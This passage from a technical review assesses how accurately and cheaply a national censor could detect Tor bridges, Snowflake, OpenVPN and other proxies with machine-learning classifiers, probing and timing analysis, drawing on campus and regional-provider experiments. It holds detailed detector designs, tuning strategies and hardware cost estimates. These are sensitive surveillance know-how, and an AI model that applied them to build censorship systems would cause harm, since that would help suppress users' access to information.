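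*Detection of Tor network obfuscated traffic using Bidirectional Generative Adversarial Network* (2025), which covers obfs4 and Snowflake, reports a more demanding test on rare traffic. Its classifier had an accuracy of 98.25% on balanced data. With 1,000 samples of the common class for every one sample in each of three rare classes, its average F1 on the rare classes was still above 90.8%. If precision and recall were about equal, that is roughly one false flag per 10,000 common flows for each rare class. This is much better than the balanced figure suggests, but at λ = 1,000,000 precision would still be only about 1%.

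*Efficacy of Full-Packet Encryption in Mitigating Protocol Detection* (Parker, 2024) tested a newer VPN protocol called ACC, which encrypts whole packets so that they resemble noise. Parker recorded about four million packets over three weeks on a machine that hosted a public website, kept an eighth of them, and encrypted copies with ACC's software. Parker then used a decision tree to tell the copies from the originals. Over several runs with 78,925 test packets each, it missed at most seven ACC packets and flagged no ordinary packets as ACC.

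The same study gives evidence against reading much into this result. When Parker replaced the ordinary packets with random bytes, none of eight kinds of classifier did better than chance. The tree had therefore learned to recognise packets that look random, as the fixed rules of Wang and colleagues and of the Great Firewall also do. On a real network it would probably flag other random-looking traffic too, but all the benign packets in the study came from one machine. Parker had also removed the network headers so that the classifiers could not rely on them.

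### Pretrained models and leaked answers

Since about 2020, researchers have borrowed methods from language models. They first train a transformer, the type of neural network behind those models, to predict hidden bytes in unlabelled traffic. After this stage, called pretraining, they train it further on labelled examples of the task they care about. ET-BERT, the best-known of these models, treats a packet's bytes as words in a sentence, while YaTC arranges the packets of a flow as an image. Researchers have reported up to 98% accuracy for such models on encrypted traffic, and the designers of some attributed the success to patterns in the encrypted bytes.

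Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) found in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* that much of this accuracy came from the way researchers had divided the data. If a recording of one visit to a website contains 200 packets and researchers assign packets to training and testing at random, most of the 200 end up in the training set and a few in the test set. TCP numbers the bytes that each side sends, starting from a random value for each connection, so packets from one connection carry numbers close to each other and far from those of nearly every other connection. A model can use these numbers to match a test packet to its connection and give it the label that the connection had in training, a fault called data leakage. This does not work on a live network, because every new connection starts from new random numbers.

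Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on ET-BERT in a task where the model had to name which of 120 websites a packet came from:

| Test condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Packets divided at random | 97.4% |
| The same model, with sequence numbers and timestamps scrambled in the test packets | 19.5% |
| Model trained and tested without sequence numbers and timestamps | 52.2% |
| Each connection kept whole, in either training or testing | 28.0% |

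Guessing would score under 1%, so the model learned something. Part of the drop in the last row may also come from the training set, which was smaller and had equal numbers of packets per site. But pretraining contributed almost nothing in the leaky test, where a copy of ET-BERT that started from random values scored 97.1%.

Some results were still good when the data were divided properly. When the models judged whole flows instead of single packets, netFound identified the website 90.8% of the time, though it was up to 2,000 times slower than a simple classifier. On single packets, ordinary tree-based classifiers beat the pretrained models, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to measurements that networking experts had chosen by hand. Without IP addresses, the tree-based classifiers' F1 scores on the 120 websites fell by about half, to around 40%, while the best pretrained model scored only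 13%. A censor can use addresses, but a classifier that recognises known addresses works like a blocklist that needs more computation, and it will miss a new proxy.

Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers*, reached similar conclusions with a different method. They ran 348 experiments in which they scrambled or removed parts of the packets, then retrained and retested ET-BERT and YaTC. Scrambling addresses, sequence numbers, timestamps and similar fields reduced ET-BERT's average accuracy from 91% to 59% and YaTC's from 93% to 68%, across two collections with ten websites from each.

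The researchers also tested whether encrypted bytes contain a usable pattern. Given only those bytes, ET-BERT did no better than guessing. YaTC scored between 22% and 38%, but it did about as well when the researchers replaced the bytes with random ones, and better when they replaced them with a constant value. The encrypted data therefore gave no clue beyond its length, which is consistent with what the designers of modern encryption intend.

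Some newer work uses stricter methods. *ProtoTab* (2026) excludes identifying fields and keeps each flow whole when dividing the data. It reports that removing leakage typically lowers accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) removes site names from the opening messages before testing. One of the older models in its comparison still identified websites and services with 76% to 87% accuracy, depending on the dataset. That accuracy is useful for research on what encryption reveals, but a censor that blocked flows based on such a classifier's output would make far too many mistakes.

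### The public datasets

Few research groups can record traffic on a national network, so many rely on public collections. The most popular come from the University of New Brunswick in Canada and date from 2016. Researchers there generated the traffic themselves in controlled conditions. ISCXVPN2016 contains traffic from six kinds of service, such as chat, email and video, with and without a VPN. ISCXTor2016 contains similar traffic with and without Tor.

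High scores on the Tor collection appeared quickly. *Machine Learning Approach for Detection of nonTor Traffic* (2017) reports 99.8% accuracy, with a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 1.2%. Since the study treats ordinary traffic as the class to detect, the 1.2% is the share of Tor flows mistaken for ordinary ones, which a censor would count as misses. *Distinguishing Tor From Other Encrypted Network Traffic Through Character Analysis* (2024) reports perfect precision and recall for a model that used the first 54 bytes of each packet. An Ethernet header, an IP header and a TCP header without options take up exactly 54 bytes, so the input probably included the addresses and port numbers of both machines. In a collection made with a few computers, those alone could be enough to identify the Tor traffic.

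Wickramasinghe and colleagues counted a session as encrypted if it used a recognised encryption protocol such as TLS or QUIC. By that measure, 98.9% of the sessions in ISCXVPN2016 and 89.3% of those in ISCXTor2016 were unencrypted. The VPN figure may be too high, because a VPN protocol that the analysis software did not recognise would count as unencrypted. But many of the encrypted sessions used now-obsolete methods such as RC4 and 3DES, and collections from 2016 cannot include traffic from newer tools such as REALITY.

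Both collections remain in use. All eight earlier pretrained models that Zhao and colleagues reviewed had used ISCXVPN2016, and Lantern's machine-made digest of research papers lists a score of 97.65% on ISCXTor2016 for TrafficMoE, a 2026 model. Researchers use old data partly to compare new models with earlier ones, which is reasonable, but this favors whichever model best fits the quirks of the collection.

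### From a dataset to a country

Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on a VPN collection with equal numbers of VPN and ordinary flows, and makes both kinds of error equally often. Its FPR is then 1%. In the invented country with 100 billion benign flows a day, it would wrongly flag a billion of them, and at λ = 1,000 its precision would be about 9%. Even that precision depends on the FPR staying at 1% outside the laboratory, and the FPR of Wang and colleagues' decision trees did not stay the same from one computer to another.

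Small test sets cannot establish the low error rates that a censor needs. If a classifier makes no mistakes on n independent benign flows, the 95% upper confidence bound on its FPR is about 3/n. A test with no errors on 1,000 flows therefore shows only that the FPR is probably below 0.3%. To show that it is below one in a million, researchers would need about three million independent benign flows without a false alarm, and flows from one website or one virtual machine are not independent. The 14 million campus flows of 2015 are still unusual because there are so many of them and they come from real users.

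The variety of the traffic matters as much as the amount. A laboratory collection usually contains a few popular applications, while a country's traffic includes business software, games, cameras and badly configured servers. A classifier may mistake an ordinary service missing from its training data for a proxy, and the laboratory test will not reveal the error. The collected circumvention traffic can be just as narrow. When Hussain and colleagues made each proxy imitate a different legitimate server, a classifier trained on some of these proxies caught only 8.5% of the traffic modelled on servers it had not seen, at a 1% false positive rate.

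Benign traffic also changes over time. In the 2015 campus test, the tree for obfs4 wrongly flagged about 0.1% of the unencrypted web flows and 1.4% of the TLS flows. Its overall FPR was 0.3% because most of the campus flows were unencrypted. By October 2024, more than 93% of the pages loaded in Chrome were encrypted, according to Google figures that Wickramasinghe and colleagues cite. If the two rates had stayed the same, the shift to TLS alone would have raised the tree's FPR on web traffic to about 1.3%.

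## Tests on live networks

Live-network tests use real users' traffic in place of the laboratory's benign traffic. The researchers receive a copy of a working network's traffic, add circumvention flows they generate, and count how many flows of each kind the classifier flags. They cannot check what the real users were doing, so they count all of those users' flows as benign. This is nearly true in a country with little censorship, where the few real circumvention flows make the measured false-positive rate slightly too high. A censor in a country where many people use circumvention tools could not measure its own false-positive rate this way, because some of the flows counted as false positives would be actual circumvention.

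### Two weeks on a campus network

In March and April 2022, Wails and colleagues recorded two weeks of traffic on a university's WiFi network. Their equipment received a copy of every packet and kept the sizes of up to 5,000 packets per flow, plus statistics on entropy and timing, but no contents. It recorded 54.4 million flows to about 600,000 servers, counting each combination of address and port as one server. Meanwhile, eight machines on the same network opened popular websites through Tor Browser, which added 83,002 obfs4 flows and several million Snowflake flows. Because these machines and the real users shared a network, the classifier could not tell their traffic apart by network-specific delays or packet sizes. No server appeared in both the training and the test data. The test data contained 13.4 million TCP flows and about 545,000 UDP flows.

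The researchers first retrained the decision tree that Wang and colleagues had used against obfs4 in 2015. They tried four versions, each with different measurements:

| Measurements | obfs4 flows found | FPR | Precision at λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 98% | 6% | 2% |
| Packet sizes | 97% | 5% | 2% |
| Time between acknowledgements | 82% | 21% | under 1% |
| Entropy and packet sizes | 98% | 3% | 3% |

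Wails and colleagues think their more varied benign traffic may explain why the entropy version did so much worse than in 2015, when its false positive rate was about 0.3%.

The false-positive rate also depended on how common the traffic was. The researchers used a flow's destination port as a sign of its protocol, since most services have a customary port. The entropy tree wrongly flagged 11% of flows to ports missing from its training data, 15% of those to ports outside the hundred most common, and 19% of those to ports outside the thousand most common. Tools like obfs4 are designed to hide among this miscellaneous traffic, so the tree was least reliable on the traffic a censor would most need it to classify. Blocking rare protocols could also disrupt important systems that use them.

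The researchers used expert knowledge to rewrite the entropy-and-size tree so that it checked, for instance, whether a flow's entropy values matched those of truly random bytes and whether its most common packet was full-sized. The new version kept its precision at base rates about a thousand times lower than the original could handle, but it found only 47% of obfs4 flows. Many censors might accept missing the rest, since the filter will still catch a user who opens many connections. However, a small change to obfs4 defeated the hand-tuned version completely.

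The best neural network detected every obfs4 flow, with the FPR of 0.29% used in the calculations above. Its FPR had been 0.051% on the 50,000 benign flows the researchers used to choose the network and set its threshold. The rate rose almost sixfold even though both samples came from the same campus in the same fortnight. The smaller sample came from the part of the data used for training, while the final test contained only new servers. Unfamiliar servers, which a national censor would encounter every day, are therefore a likely cause of the increase.

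Snowflake gave both the best and the worst results. Its data connections were easy to recognise by their length. The classifier detected all of them and wrongly flagged 0.0057% of other UDP flows, giving a precision of 95% at λ = 1,000. But the UDP test was small, and that rate amounts to only about 30 wrong flags. The rate was 0.054% on ports missing from the training data, which would reduce precision to 65%. Most UDP flows on the campus were short DNS lookups. Long video calls, which use the same technology as Snowflake, would be harder to tell apart from it, but the published rates do not separate them out.

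The user's request to Snowflake's broker was much harder to detect because it is a genuine TLS connection, like most of the campus's TCP traffic. The classifier detected 98% of these requests but also flagged 18% of benign TCP flows. In the smaller sample, it had detected 49% of the requests and wrongly flagged 0.6% of benign flows, so a threshold chosen in advance did not predict how the classifier would perform.

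### Finding servers on the campus network

The server-level rule described earlier adds up the neural network's classifications of all flows to one server. Among the 410,911 servers in the test data, the rule mislabelled more than a thousand when it used one flow per server, about one after 20 flows per server, and none after at most 38. These counts are averages over ten repetitions with different training samples. The rule also found every bridge.

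Its reported error rate of about one server in 400,000 comes from dividing one wrong label by all the servers in the test, including those with too few flows to classify. Among the roughly one in ten that the rule could classify, the rate was closer to one in 40,000, and an estimate based on a single error could easily be several times too low or too high. If a country's users sent enough flows to ten million benign servers, a rate of one in 40,000 would produce 250 wrong blocks, few enough for a censor to check by hand.

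"Every bridge" means 15 bridges that the researchers ran themselves. Eight used obfs4 and seven used a modified version, with a separate classifier for each version. Detecting all eight obfs4 bridges is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 69% (the 95% lower bound). The eight were also far from independent, because they all ran the same software on Google's cloud service and served the same automated browsers.

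The obfs4 bridges in the test were unusually busy. The automated browsers started a fresh copy of Tor Browser for every page, so each bridge received about 10,000 flows in two weeks, far more than the 32 the rule needs. A person who keeps Tor Browser open sends most traffic through one long connection to the bridge. The test is therefore good evidence that a censor could find a popular bridge quickly, but weak evidence about a private bridge with three or four users.

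In their conference slides, Wails and colleagues concluded that classifying single flows is probably too noisy for a censor, but that classifying servers greatly improves the results with little extra equipment. The server-level test did not cover Snowflake's short-lived proxies.

### OpenVPN at a regional provider

A separate group of researchers has run three tests at Merit, a regional American internet provider that serves about a million people. The first targeted OpenVPN, the protocol that commercial VPN services use most. In *OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting*, Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) combined a passive filter with active probing, much as China does against Shadowsocks.

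Every OpenVPN packet has an unencrypted byte that gives its type, such as "reset", "control" or "data". The filter reads this byte in a flow's first 100 data packets and flags the flow if the byte takes between four and ten different values and the two opening values do not recur after the handshake. Because the filter counts different values instead of looking for particular ones, it also works against a popular disguise that scrambles each packet with a fixed key. The scrambling changes the type byte in the same way each time, so packets of the same type still match.

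OpenVPN also has its own acknowledgement packets, which all have the same length and appear almost only during the handshake. The filter identifies that length from the opening exchange, divides the first 100 packets into groups of ten, and counts the packets of that length in each group. A typical OpenVPN flow has a few in the first groups and almost none after the fifth. This method works even when the VPN runs inside another encrypted tunnel, provided the tunnel does not pad its packets. The researchers took the cut-offs from a decision tree trained on 24,069 flows from the provider and 2,200 VPN flows, then wrote them down as fixed limits, a small example of the laboratory use of machine learning described earlier.

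The filter passes the addresses of suspected servers to a probing system. Most commercial OpenVPN servers do not reply to unauthenticated clients, but the system can still identify them by when they close the connection. It first sends a complete opening message without a valid key, and the server closes the connection at once. It then sends the same message without the last byte, and the server waits for that byte until a timer runs out. Few other programs behave this way, and further probes exclude most of those that do.

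The probes do not work on servers that use UDP or run inside another tunnel. For these, the prober looked for an ordinary OpenVPN server among the eight neighbouring addresses, because VPN companies often host disguised servers near ordinary ones. It found one near 34 of the 41 disguised configurations on sale. VPN companies could remove this weakness by hosting the disguised servers elsewhere.

In August 2021 the researchers ran the system for a week on an eighth of the flows that passed one of Merit's routers. It identified 1,718 of 2,000 ordinary OpenVPN flows that they had generated (86%) and 1,468 of 2,020 disguised ones (73%). Among the provider's own traffic, about 10.1 million flows were long enough to judge, and the numbers shrank at each stage:

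| Stage | Flows remaining | Share of flows judged |
|---|---|---|
| Long enough to judge | 10,070,994 | 100% |
| Flagged by the filter | 75,850 | 0.75% |
| Confirmed by probing | 3,638 | 0.036% |
| No other evidence of OpenVPN | 393 | 0.0039% |

The researchers looked for independent evidence that the 3,638 confirmed flows were VPN traffic. Some servers openly answered as OpenVPN, and others had certificates or address records that named a VPN company. That left 393 flows unexplained, so the false-positive rate was at most 0.0039%. Without probing, the filter's false-positive rate would have been about 0.7%, as high as that of some classifiers that Wails and colleagues judged too noisy.

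A single client and server accounted for 2,580 of the 3,638 flows. The client appears to have been a university smart locker that contacted its manufacturer's server every four minutes over OpenVPN. The system correctly identified the protocol, but blocking the connection would have disabled the locker without stopping any circumvention. If the locker's flows count as errors, the false positive rate rises to about 0.03%. Companies use VPNs for ordinary business, so a rule that recognises the protocol perfectly can still block many legitimate connections.

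### A handshake inside another connection

OpenVPN has a recognisable format, but many tools made for circumvention do not. Xue and colleagues therefore looked for the hidden TLS handshake described earlier, which most proxy connections carry whatever their format.

Their detector works on the first 25 data packets of a flow. If the flow is itself TLS, the detector first discards the outer handshake, so that only a hidden one can trigger it. It sorts each packet into one of four size classes and notes its direction, which gives eight possible symbols. Three packets in a row form a pattern, so there are 512 possible patterns. One of the most informative is the usual opening of a TLS handshake, which is a medium-sized packet from the client, a large one from the server and a small one from the client.

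The detector compares the patterns in the flow with those in known TLS handshakes and in other traffic. For each group it computes a chi-squared distance,

D = Σ (p − q)² / q

where p is the share of a pattern in the flow, q is its average share in the group, and the sum runs over the 100 patterns that best separate the two groups. A flow looks like a handshake if its distance to the TLS group is small relative to its distance to the other group.

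A further test merges consecutive packets in the same direction into bursts. It measures how much any run of five bursts differs from an average TLS handshake, allowing more difference for bursts whose size normally varies a lot. The detector flags the flow only if it passes both tests.

The researchers trained the classifier on 26.5 million TLS flows and 7 million other flows from Merit's live traffic, which standard software had labelled automatically. They needed no examples of circumvention traffic. A censor could do the same with its own traffic, without collecting new examples for each new tool, although tools that pad their packets heavily required adjusted versions of the classifier.

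The test at Merit began in March 2023 and lasted 30 days. A browser visited 1,000 popular websites through 23 configurations of circumvention tools while the detector watched an eighth of the flows at one router. With one set of thresholds, it found these shares of circumventing flows:

| Tool | Flows found |
|---|---|
| Shadowsocks | 85% |
| VMess | 77% |
| VLESS over TLS | 75% |
| Trojan over TLS | 74% |
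| XTLS-Vision, which pads the opening packets | 51% |
| obfs4 | 44% |
| Tools that bundle several connections into one | 13–37% |

For XTLS-Vision and obfs4, the researchers used the adjusted versions, which had higher error rates. Bundling was the better defence because packets from other connections interrupted the handshake pattern.

The standard version flagged 63,887 of about 116 million flows from Merit's customers. Its false-positive rate was 0.054% on TLS flows and 0.44% on flows whose protocol the software could not identify. Shadowsocks and VMess fall in the unidentified group, so a censor targeting them would face the higher rate. But unidentified flows made up only 0.6% of the traffic, so the total number of errors among them was small.

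The researchers could not read the flagged flows and did not probe the servers in this test, so they looked at the characteristics of the 7,100 servers that had received those flows. A private proxy should have few clients and few site names. The flagged servers had fewer clients than average but more site names, and many prominent ones belonged to streaming services, games and content delivery networks. Most of the flags were therefore probably errors. A censor that blocked a server after one flag would have cut off thousands of legitimate servers in a month, including some that host many sites, based on traffic through one router.

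The detection rates in the table also depend on the researchers' decision to restrict the browser to TLS 1.2, an older version whose handshake takes an extra round trip and is easier to recognise. When they let the browser and the websites choose, 38% of flows used TLS 1.2 and almost all the rest used TLS 1.3. A detector built for TLS 1.2 would find roughly 30% of a proxy user's flows under these conditions. A detector for TLS 1.3 found more but made many more errors, and Xue and colleagues concluded that a censor would do better to target only TLS 1.2 for now. That approach will become less effective as websites upgrade.

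At a national firewall, Xue and colleagues expected, the detector would probably flag more legitimate connections than proxied ones.

### Answers that arrive too late

Padding changes the size of packets but usually not their timing. In *The Discriminative Power of Cross-layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic* (2025), Xue, Stanley and colleagues tested whether the delay described earlier, between a proxy's acknowledgement and its answer, could by itself expose the proxy.

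An observer can easily measure how long an acknowledgement takes, because TCP numbers the data and each packet can be matched to its acknowledgement. The answer to a request is harder to identify, since the contents are encrypted and several requests may overlap. The researchers shifted the times of the outgoing packets forward a millisecond at a time and used the shift that best lined them up with the incoming packets as their estimate of the time between request and answer. They repeated this for successive groups of three exchanges and subtracted the acknowledgement time from each estimate.

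The detector treats a difference of at least 15 milliseconds as a sign of a proxy. A delay of that length corresponds to a distance of about 600 miles between the proxy and the website. In visits to 5,000 popular sites, about 5% of differences on direct connections were this long, compared with about 50% on connections through a proxy. In the simplest version of the calculation, each long difference multiplies the odds that the server is a proxy by 0.50 / 0.05 = 10, and each short one multiplies them by 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.53. The researchers adjusted the calculation because successive measurements on one connection are related. The detector flags the flow when the odds pass a threshold.

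Researchers tested a detector that looks for the extra delay a proxy adds, with users in Hong Kong, Chelyabinsk, Tokyo, Stockholm and Detroit and proxies in Singapore, Amsterdam and Atlanta. Over ten days they also ran it on 102 million flows from Merit's customers and set the threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of them. At that threshold, it detected between 17% and 23% of the proxied flows. The rate was about the same for every tool except obfs4, which was easier to detect because it delays packets at random. Many flows escaped because content delivery networks keep copies of popular sites close to the proxy, which leaves almost no extra delay.

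The results look stronger when measured by visit, as the detector flagged at least one flow in 71% to 83% of visits to a website. But this rate is not comparable with the published false positive rate, which applies to individual flows. Direct visits also consist of many flows, and each one could be flagged by mistake. If a direct visit opens 30 connections and each has a 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag is 26%, assuming independent errors.

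The errors were concentrated in certain services. Encrypted email on port 993 made up less than 1% of the traffic but about a third of the flags, because mail programs do not follow the simple request-and-response pattern the method assumes. Exempting email lowered the FPR to 0.6–0.7%. The researchers did not probe the flagged servers. They expected a censor to combine timing with other evidence or to add up the results for each server.

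### How the results compare

The table gives the share of the researchers' own flows that each method found and its precision if there were 1,000 benign flows for every target flow:

| Method | Real users' flows tested | Own flows found | FPR | Precision at λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, obfs4 | 13.4 million | 100% | 0.29% | 26% |
| Neural network, Snowflake data | 0.5 million | 100% | 0.0057% | 95% |
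| OpenVPN filter alone | 10.1 million | 90% | about 0.7% | 11% |
| OpenVPN filter and probing | 10.1 million | 86% (ordinary OpenVPN) | at most 0.0039% | 96% |
| Hidden TLS 1.2 handshake | 116 million | 74–85% (four common tools) | 0.054% | 58–61% |
| Timing mismatch | 102 million | 17–23% | 1% | about 2% |

The OpenVPN system was highly precise because it used probing, which works only if the server reacts in a recognisable way. Snowflake's data connections stood out because they were unlike almost everything else in a small sample of UDP traffic. The hidden-handshake and timing methods apply to the widest range of tools but were less precise. At λ = 1,000,000, every method in the table would have a precision of at most about 2%.

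The FPRs cover different sets of flows. The campus test included every flow with enough data to record. The OpenVPN test included only flows of at least 100 data packets, about one in 2,300 of those that passed the monitor, and the handshake test included only flows of at least 25 data packets. When a rule skips short flows, applying its FPR to all of a country's traffic overstates the number of wrong blocks. The earlier estimate of up to 54 million wrong blocks a day for the handshake detector was too high because it assumed the detector could classify every flow.

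A better estimate comes from Merit, where the detector flagged 63,887 flows in 30 days from a one-eighth sample, or about 17,000 a day for all the traffic at that router. If the router carried all the traffic of Merit's million users, a country of 100 million similar users would have 1.7 million wrong blocks a day. If the router carried a fifth of it, as the one in the OpenVPN test did, there would be 8.5 million. That is one wrong block a day for every 12 to 59 users, which people would notice, though the internet might still be usable.

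Skipping short flows probably also lowers λ. Browsing through a proxy tends to produce long flows, especially when a tool bundles connections, while much ordinary traffic consists of short ones. The researchers did not measure λ in any of the tests, since they chose how much circumvention traffic to add.

### From one network to a country

The benign traffic in all these tests came from a single campus or a single regional provider. Even the largest sample, 116 million flows, is about a thousandth of one day's traffic in the invented country with 100 billion flows a day. These samples therefore share, to some extent, the narrowness of laboratory collections, since a service that is rare or absent at Merit may be common in Russia or China. The smart locker and the email errors show how much one device or one type of service can affect the result. The direction of the bias is unknown, because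 a country with more varied traffic could have a higher FPR, while one whose users rely on a few large domestic platforms could have a lower one.

Researchers have also done little to test how well detectors work as traffic changes over time. In the live tests, which lasted between a week and a month, the researchers never trained a detector in one year and ran it in another, or trained it on one network and ran it on a different one. Wails and colleagues expected that a censor would have to retrain its detector regularly. The declining use of TLS 1.2, for example, would weaken a detector even if nobody tried to evade it.

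Commercial VPN servers, at least, seem to keep their addresses long enough for a censor to block the ones it detects. When Xue and colleagues repeatedly checked 180,858 known OpenVPN servers, only 2.4% had disappeared or changed their service after a week. The figure does not apply to proxies that operators move as soon as a censor blocks them. The campus test did not cover such proxies either, because its bridges stayed at fixed addresses.

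Shared servers create a different problem, because blocking their addresses also blocks other services. Several of the servers that the handshake detector flagged belonged to content delivery networks. A censor that recognises a proxy while the connection is still open can cut only that connection, as Xue and colleagues pointed out for the timing method. It would then have to classify every later connection to the address, which a blocklist makes unnecessary.

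A national gateway may also offer a worse view of traffic than Merit did. The handshake and timing methods need packets from both directions of a connection, and the researchers discarded flows from the handshake data if they had not seen both sides of the opening exchange. On a large network the two directions often take different routes. A censor would then have to place equipment where both directions pass, as they often do at Russia's devices near users, or combine records from several places.

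In other respects a censor has an advantage over the researchers. It can run a detector on its own country's traffic for weeks before blocking anything, see which services cause the errors and exempt them. Exempting email removed a third of the errors in the timing test, and exempting a list of streaming and gaming services would probably have removed many of those in the handshake test. The published FPRs come from detectors with little or no tuning of this kind, so they may overstate the error rate a patient censor would have to accept.

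### Replications and newer tests

Few of these results have been independently replicated. The clearest replication is the campus rerun of the 2015 decision tree, which produced a false-positive rate twenty times as high as the original. The three tests at Merit share a provider and several researchers, so they are weaker evidence for one another than tests by separate groups on separate networks would be.

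Newer work has not filled this gap. *Beyond RTT* (Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues, 2026) studied residential proxies, which pass strangers' traffic through ordinary people's home devices. The researchers recorded more than 110,000 proxied connections over 15 months. Detection by timing mismatch had a recall of 99% on unaltered traffic, but the benign traffic came from an emulated phone that followed a script to visit websites, which the researchers list as a limitation. At Merit, timing found about a fifth of flows. The two studies also used different proxies and measures of success, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to the background traffic alone.

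Hussain and colleagues used real traffic in 2026, again from a regional provider in the United States, but mainly to give proxies realistic patterns to copy. Like the researchers at Merit, they assumed that most of the recorded traffic was ordinary. Tests on a network inside a censoring country would be more informative, but the operators who could allow them answer to the censor, and a leak of the recorded traffic could expose users to punishment.

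## Measurements of speed and estimates of cost

The OpenVPN and handshake detectors at Merit examined an eighth of the flows at one router. That sample was enough to measure their errors, but a national censor would have to pay to examine a whole country's traffic.

### The published estimate

Wails and colleagues timed their neural networks on a server with four NVIDIA V100 GPUs. The best network, reading up to 5,000 packets per flow, classified about 3,500 flows per second on one GPU and 13,000 on all four. They compared this with the peak of 150,000 flows per second on the backbone link mentioned earlier.

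Classifying 150,000 flows takes 43 cards at the single-card speed or 46 at the four-card speed, which Wails and colleagues rounded up to 50. A card cost about 5,000 dollars when they published in 2024, so the total was at most 250,000 dollars per link. They cite an estimate that the most powerful censoring states spend billions of dollars on censorship, and conclude that medium-sized and large censors could afford the cards.

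Reading fewer packets would save little. With 100 packets per flow instead of 5,000, the same network classified 4,100 flows per second, so a link would still need 37 cards. An autoencoder, another type of neural network, ran almost twice as fast on 5,000 packets but detected only 72% of obfs4 flows in preliminary tests.

### Newer cards

The V100 dates from 2017. Later cards are faster and cost more, so the price of covering a link depends on which has risen further. The table shows three cases, with assumed speeds and prices that span a plausible range for a current data-centre card:

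| Speed relative to a V100 | Price per card | Cards per link | Cost per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | $40,000 | 9 | $360,000 |
| 10 times | $30,000 | 5 | $150,000 |
| 20 times | $25,000 | 3 | $75,000 |

The 2024 estimate falls inside this range, so its order of magnitude is still reasonable. A censor that buys the most sought-after cards competes with AI companies for them and may pay as much per classified flow as it would have in 2024. A small network can also leave a large card partly idle, which would push the cost towards the upper end of the range.

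### From one link to a country

The hypothetical country from the earlier calculations has 100 million users and 100 billion benign flows a day, or 1.16 million per second on average. If the evening peak is twice the average, the censor must handle 2.3 million flows per second, about as many as 15 of the backbone links carry at their busiest. The cards would cost 3.9 million dollars at the published price.

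The number of flows is the least certain input. The following table varies it, using V100 cards at 3,000 flows per second each, the speed implied by 50 cards per link:

| Traffic classified | Flows per second at peak | Cards | Cost of cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 2% of flows that go to rented servers | 46,000 | 16 | $80,000 |
| All flows, 100 million users, 1,000 flows each a day | 2.3 million | 770 | $3.9 million |
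| All flows, 100 million users, 10,000 flows each a day | 23 million | 7,700 | $39 million |
| All flows, one billion users, 10,000 flows each a day | 230 million | 77,000 | $390 million |

With the newer cards, the second row would cost between 1.2 and 5.6 million dollars. Electricity adds little. If each V100 draws 300 watts, 770 of them use about two million kilowatt-hours a year, which costs 200,000 dollars at ten cents each.

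A state that spends billions on censorship could afford even the hardware in the last row, though 77,000 cards would be a large purchase. A smaller state could afford the hardware in the second row.

### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate covers only the cards, not the equipment that must capture the packets, sort them into flows and record their sizes before a card can classify the flows. The cost of that equipment depends on the volume of data, whereas the number of cards depends on the number of flows. If each of the 100 million users moves one gigabyte a day, the country's traffic averages 9.3 terabits per second and peaks at about 18.5.

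The campus capture machine had two network cards that could each receive 10 gigabits per second. Its software spread the packets over 36 parallel queues and kept each flow until it ended, reached 5,000 packets or was 60 seconds old. Receiving the country's peak traffic would take about 930 such machines. At an assumed 10,000 dollars each, they would cost 9.3 million dollars, more than twice as much as the accelerators. The campus test is weak evidence of the software's speed, because the machine recorded only about 45 flows per second on average.

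A censor that already runs DPI equipment has paid for much of this, since that equipment sorts packets into flows. It can also ignore the rest of a flow once it has the packets the classifier needs, which excludes most of the data in long video streams. Storing the packet sizes takes little memory. If a link carries 150,000 new flows per second and the equipment holds each for 60 seconds, it holds nine million flows at once. At two bytes per packet size and 5,000 packets per flow, the sizes would occupy at most 90 gigabytes.

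In a week-long live test in November 2024, a single server running the system described in *FastFlow* (2025) classified a copy of all traffic between a university and the internet. It handled up to about 50,000 simultaneous flows without performance problems. The system identified applications, not circumvention tools, and it classified only about 82% of social media flows correctly. A filtering device close to users might see a similar amount of traffic, but equipment at a national gateway would see far more.

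Retraining needs little computing. One pass over 100,000 example flows took the best network at most 47 seconds on Wails and colleagues' server, and all their networks needed fewer than 50 passes, so training on that many examples would take less than 40 minutes. Staff cost more, because engineers have to collect fresh examples, check the errors and maintain lists of exceptions. Thirty engineers at an assumed 60,000 dollars a year each would cost 1.8 million dollars a year, so within about two years the censor would have spent as much on them as on the 770 cards.

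Spreading the equipment over many sites also raises the cost. Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues found TSPU devices in 650 Russian networks. Putting two V100 cards in each network, one as a spare, would take 1,300 cards and cost 6.5 million dollars, even if most of the cards sat idle. The censor could instead leave only the capture equipment with the operators and send packet sizes to a central cluster. With 500 packet sizes per flow at two bytes each, the invented country would send at most 18.5 gigabits per second at peak, a thousandth of its traffic.

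### When the verdict can wait

A censor that wants to cut a connection in progress needs a quick verdict, and waiting for packets usually delays that verdict more than computing does. *ServeFlow* (Liu, Shaowang and colleagues, 2024) reports a median wait of tens of milliseconds for a flow's second packet, with some waits lasting many minutes. Classifying a first packet took 0.05 milliseconds with a decision tree and about 0.5 milliseconds with a convolutional network. A verdict based on hundreds of packets comes even later, when the user may already have loaded the page.

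This matters much less if the censor wants a list of proxy servers. The server-level rule needs 32 flows to classify a server, so the early flows get through in any case. Once the server is on the list, the censor can block every later connection to it without running the classifier again.

The censor can also store packet sizes during the evening peak and classify them at night. It then needs only enough cards for the average load, which halves the number needed in the invented country. At 1,000 bytes per flow, the stored data would be at most 100 terabytes a day, and much less in practice because most flows are short. The delay still matters against proxies that disappear within hours, such as Snowflake's.

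The server-level rule adds almost nothing to the cost because it requires only two counts per server. Wails and colleagues found that their better classifiers never needed more than 128 observations, even at an error rate of one in 10¹⁵, so seven bits are enough for each count, or 14 bits per server. Counters for all 2¹⁶ ports on all 2³² IPv4 addresses would take 448 TiB, which they give as roughly 500 TiB, and would fit on about 25 consumer hard drives.

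Hard drives are too slow to update a million scattered counters per second, but the counters can fit in memory because the censor only needs them for servers that people contact. The campus network's users contacted about 600,000 servers in two weeks. If a country's users contacted ten million, a table with eight bytes for each server's address, port and counters would take 80 megabytes, which fits in the memory of an ordinary phone.

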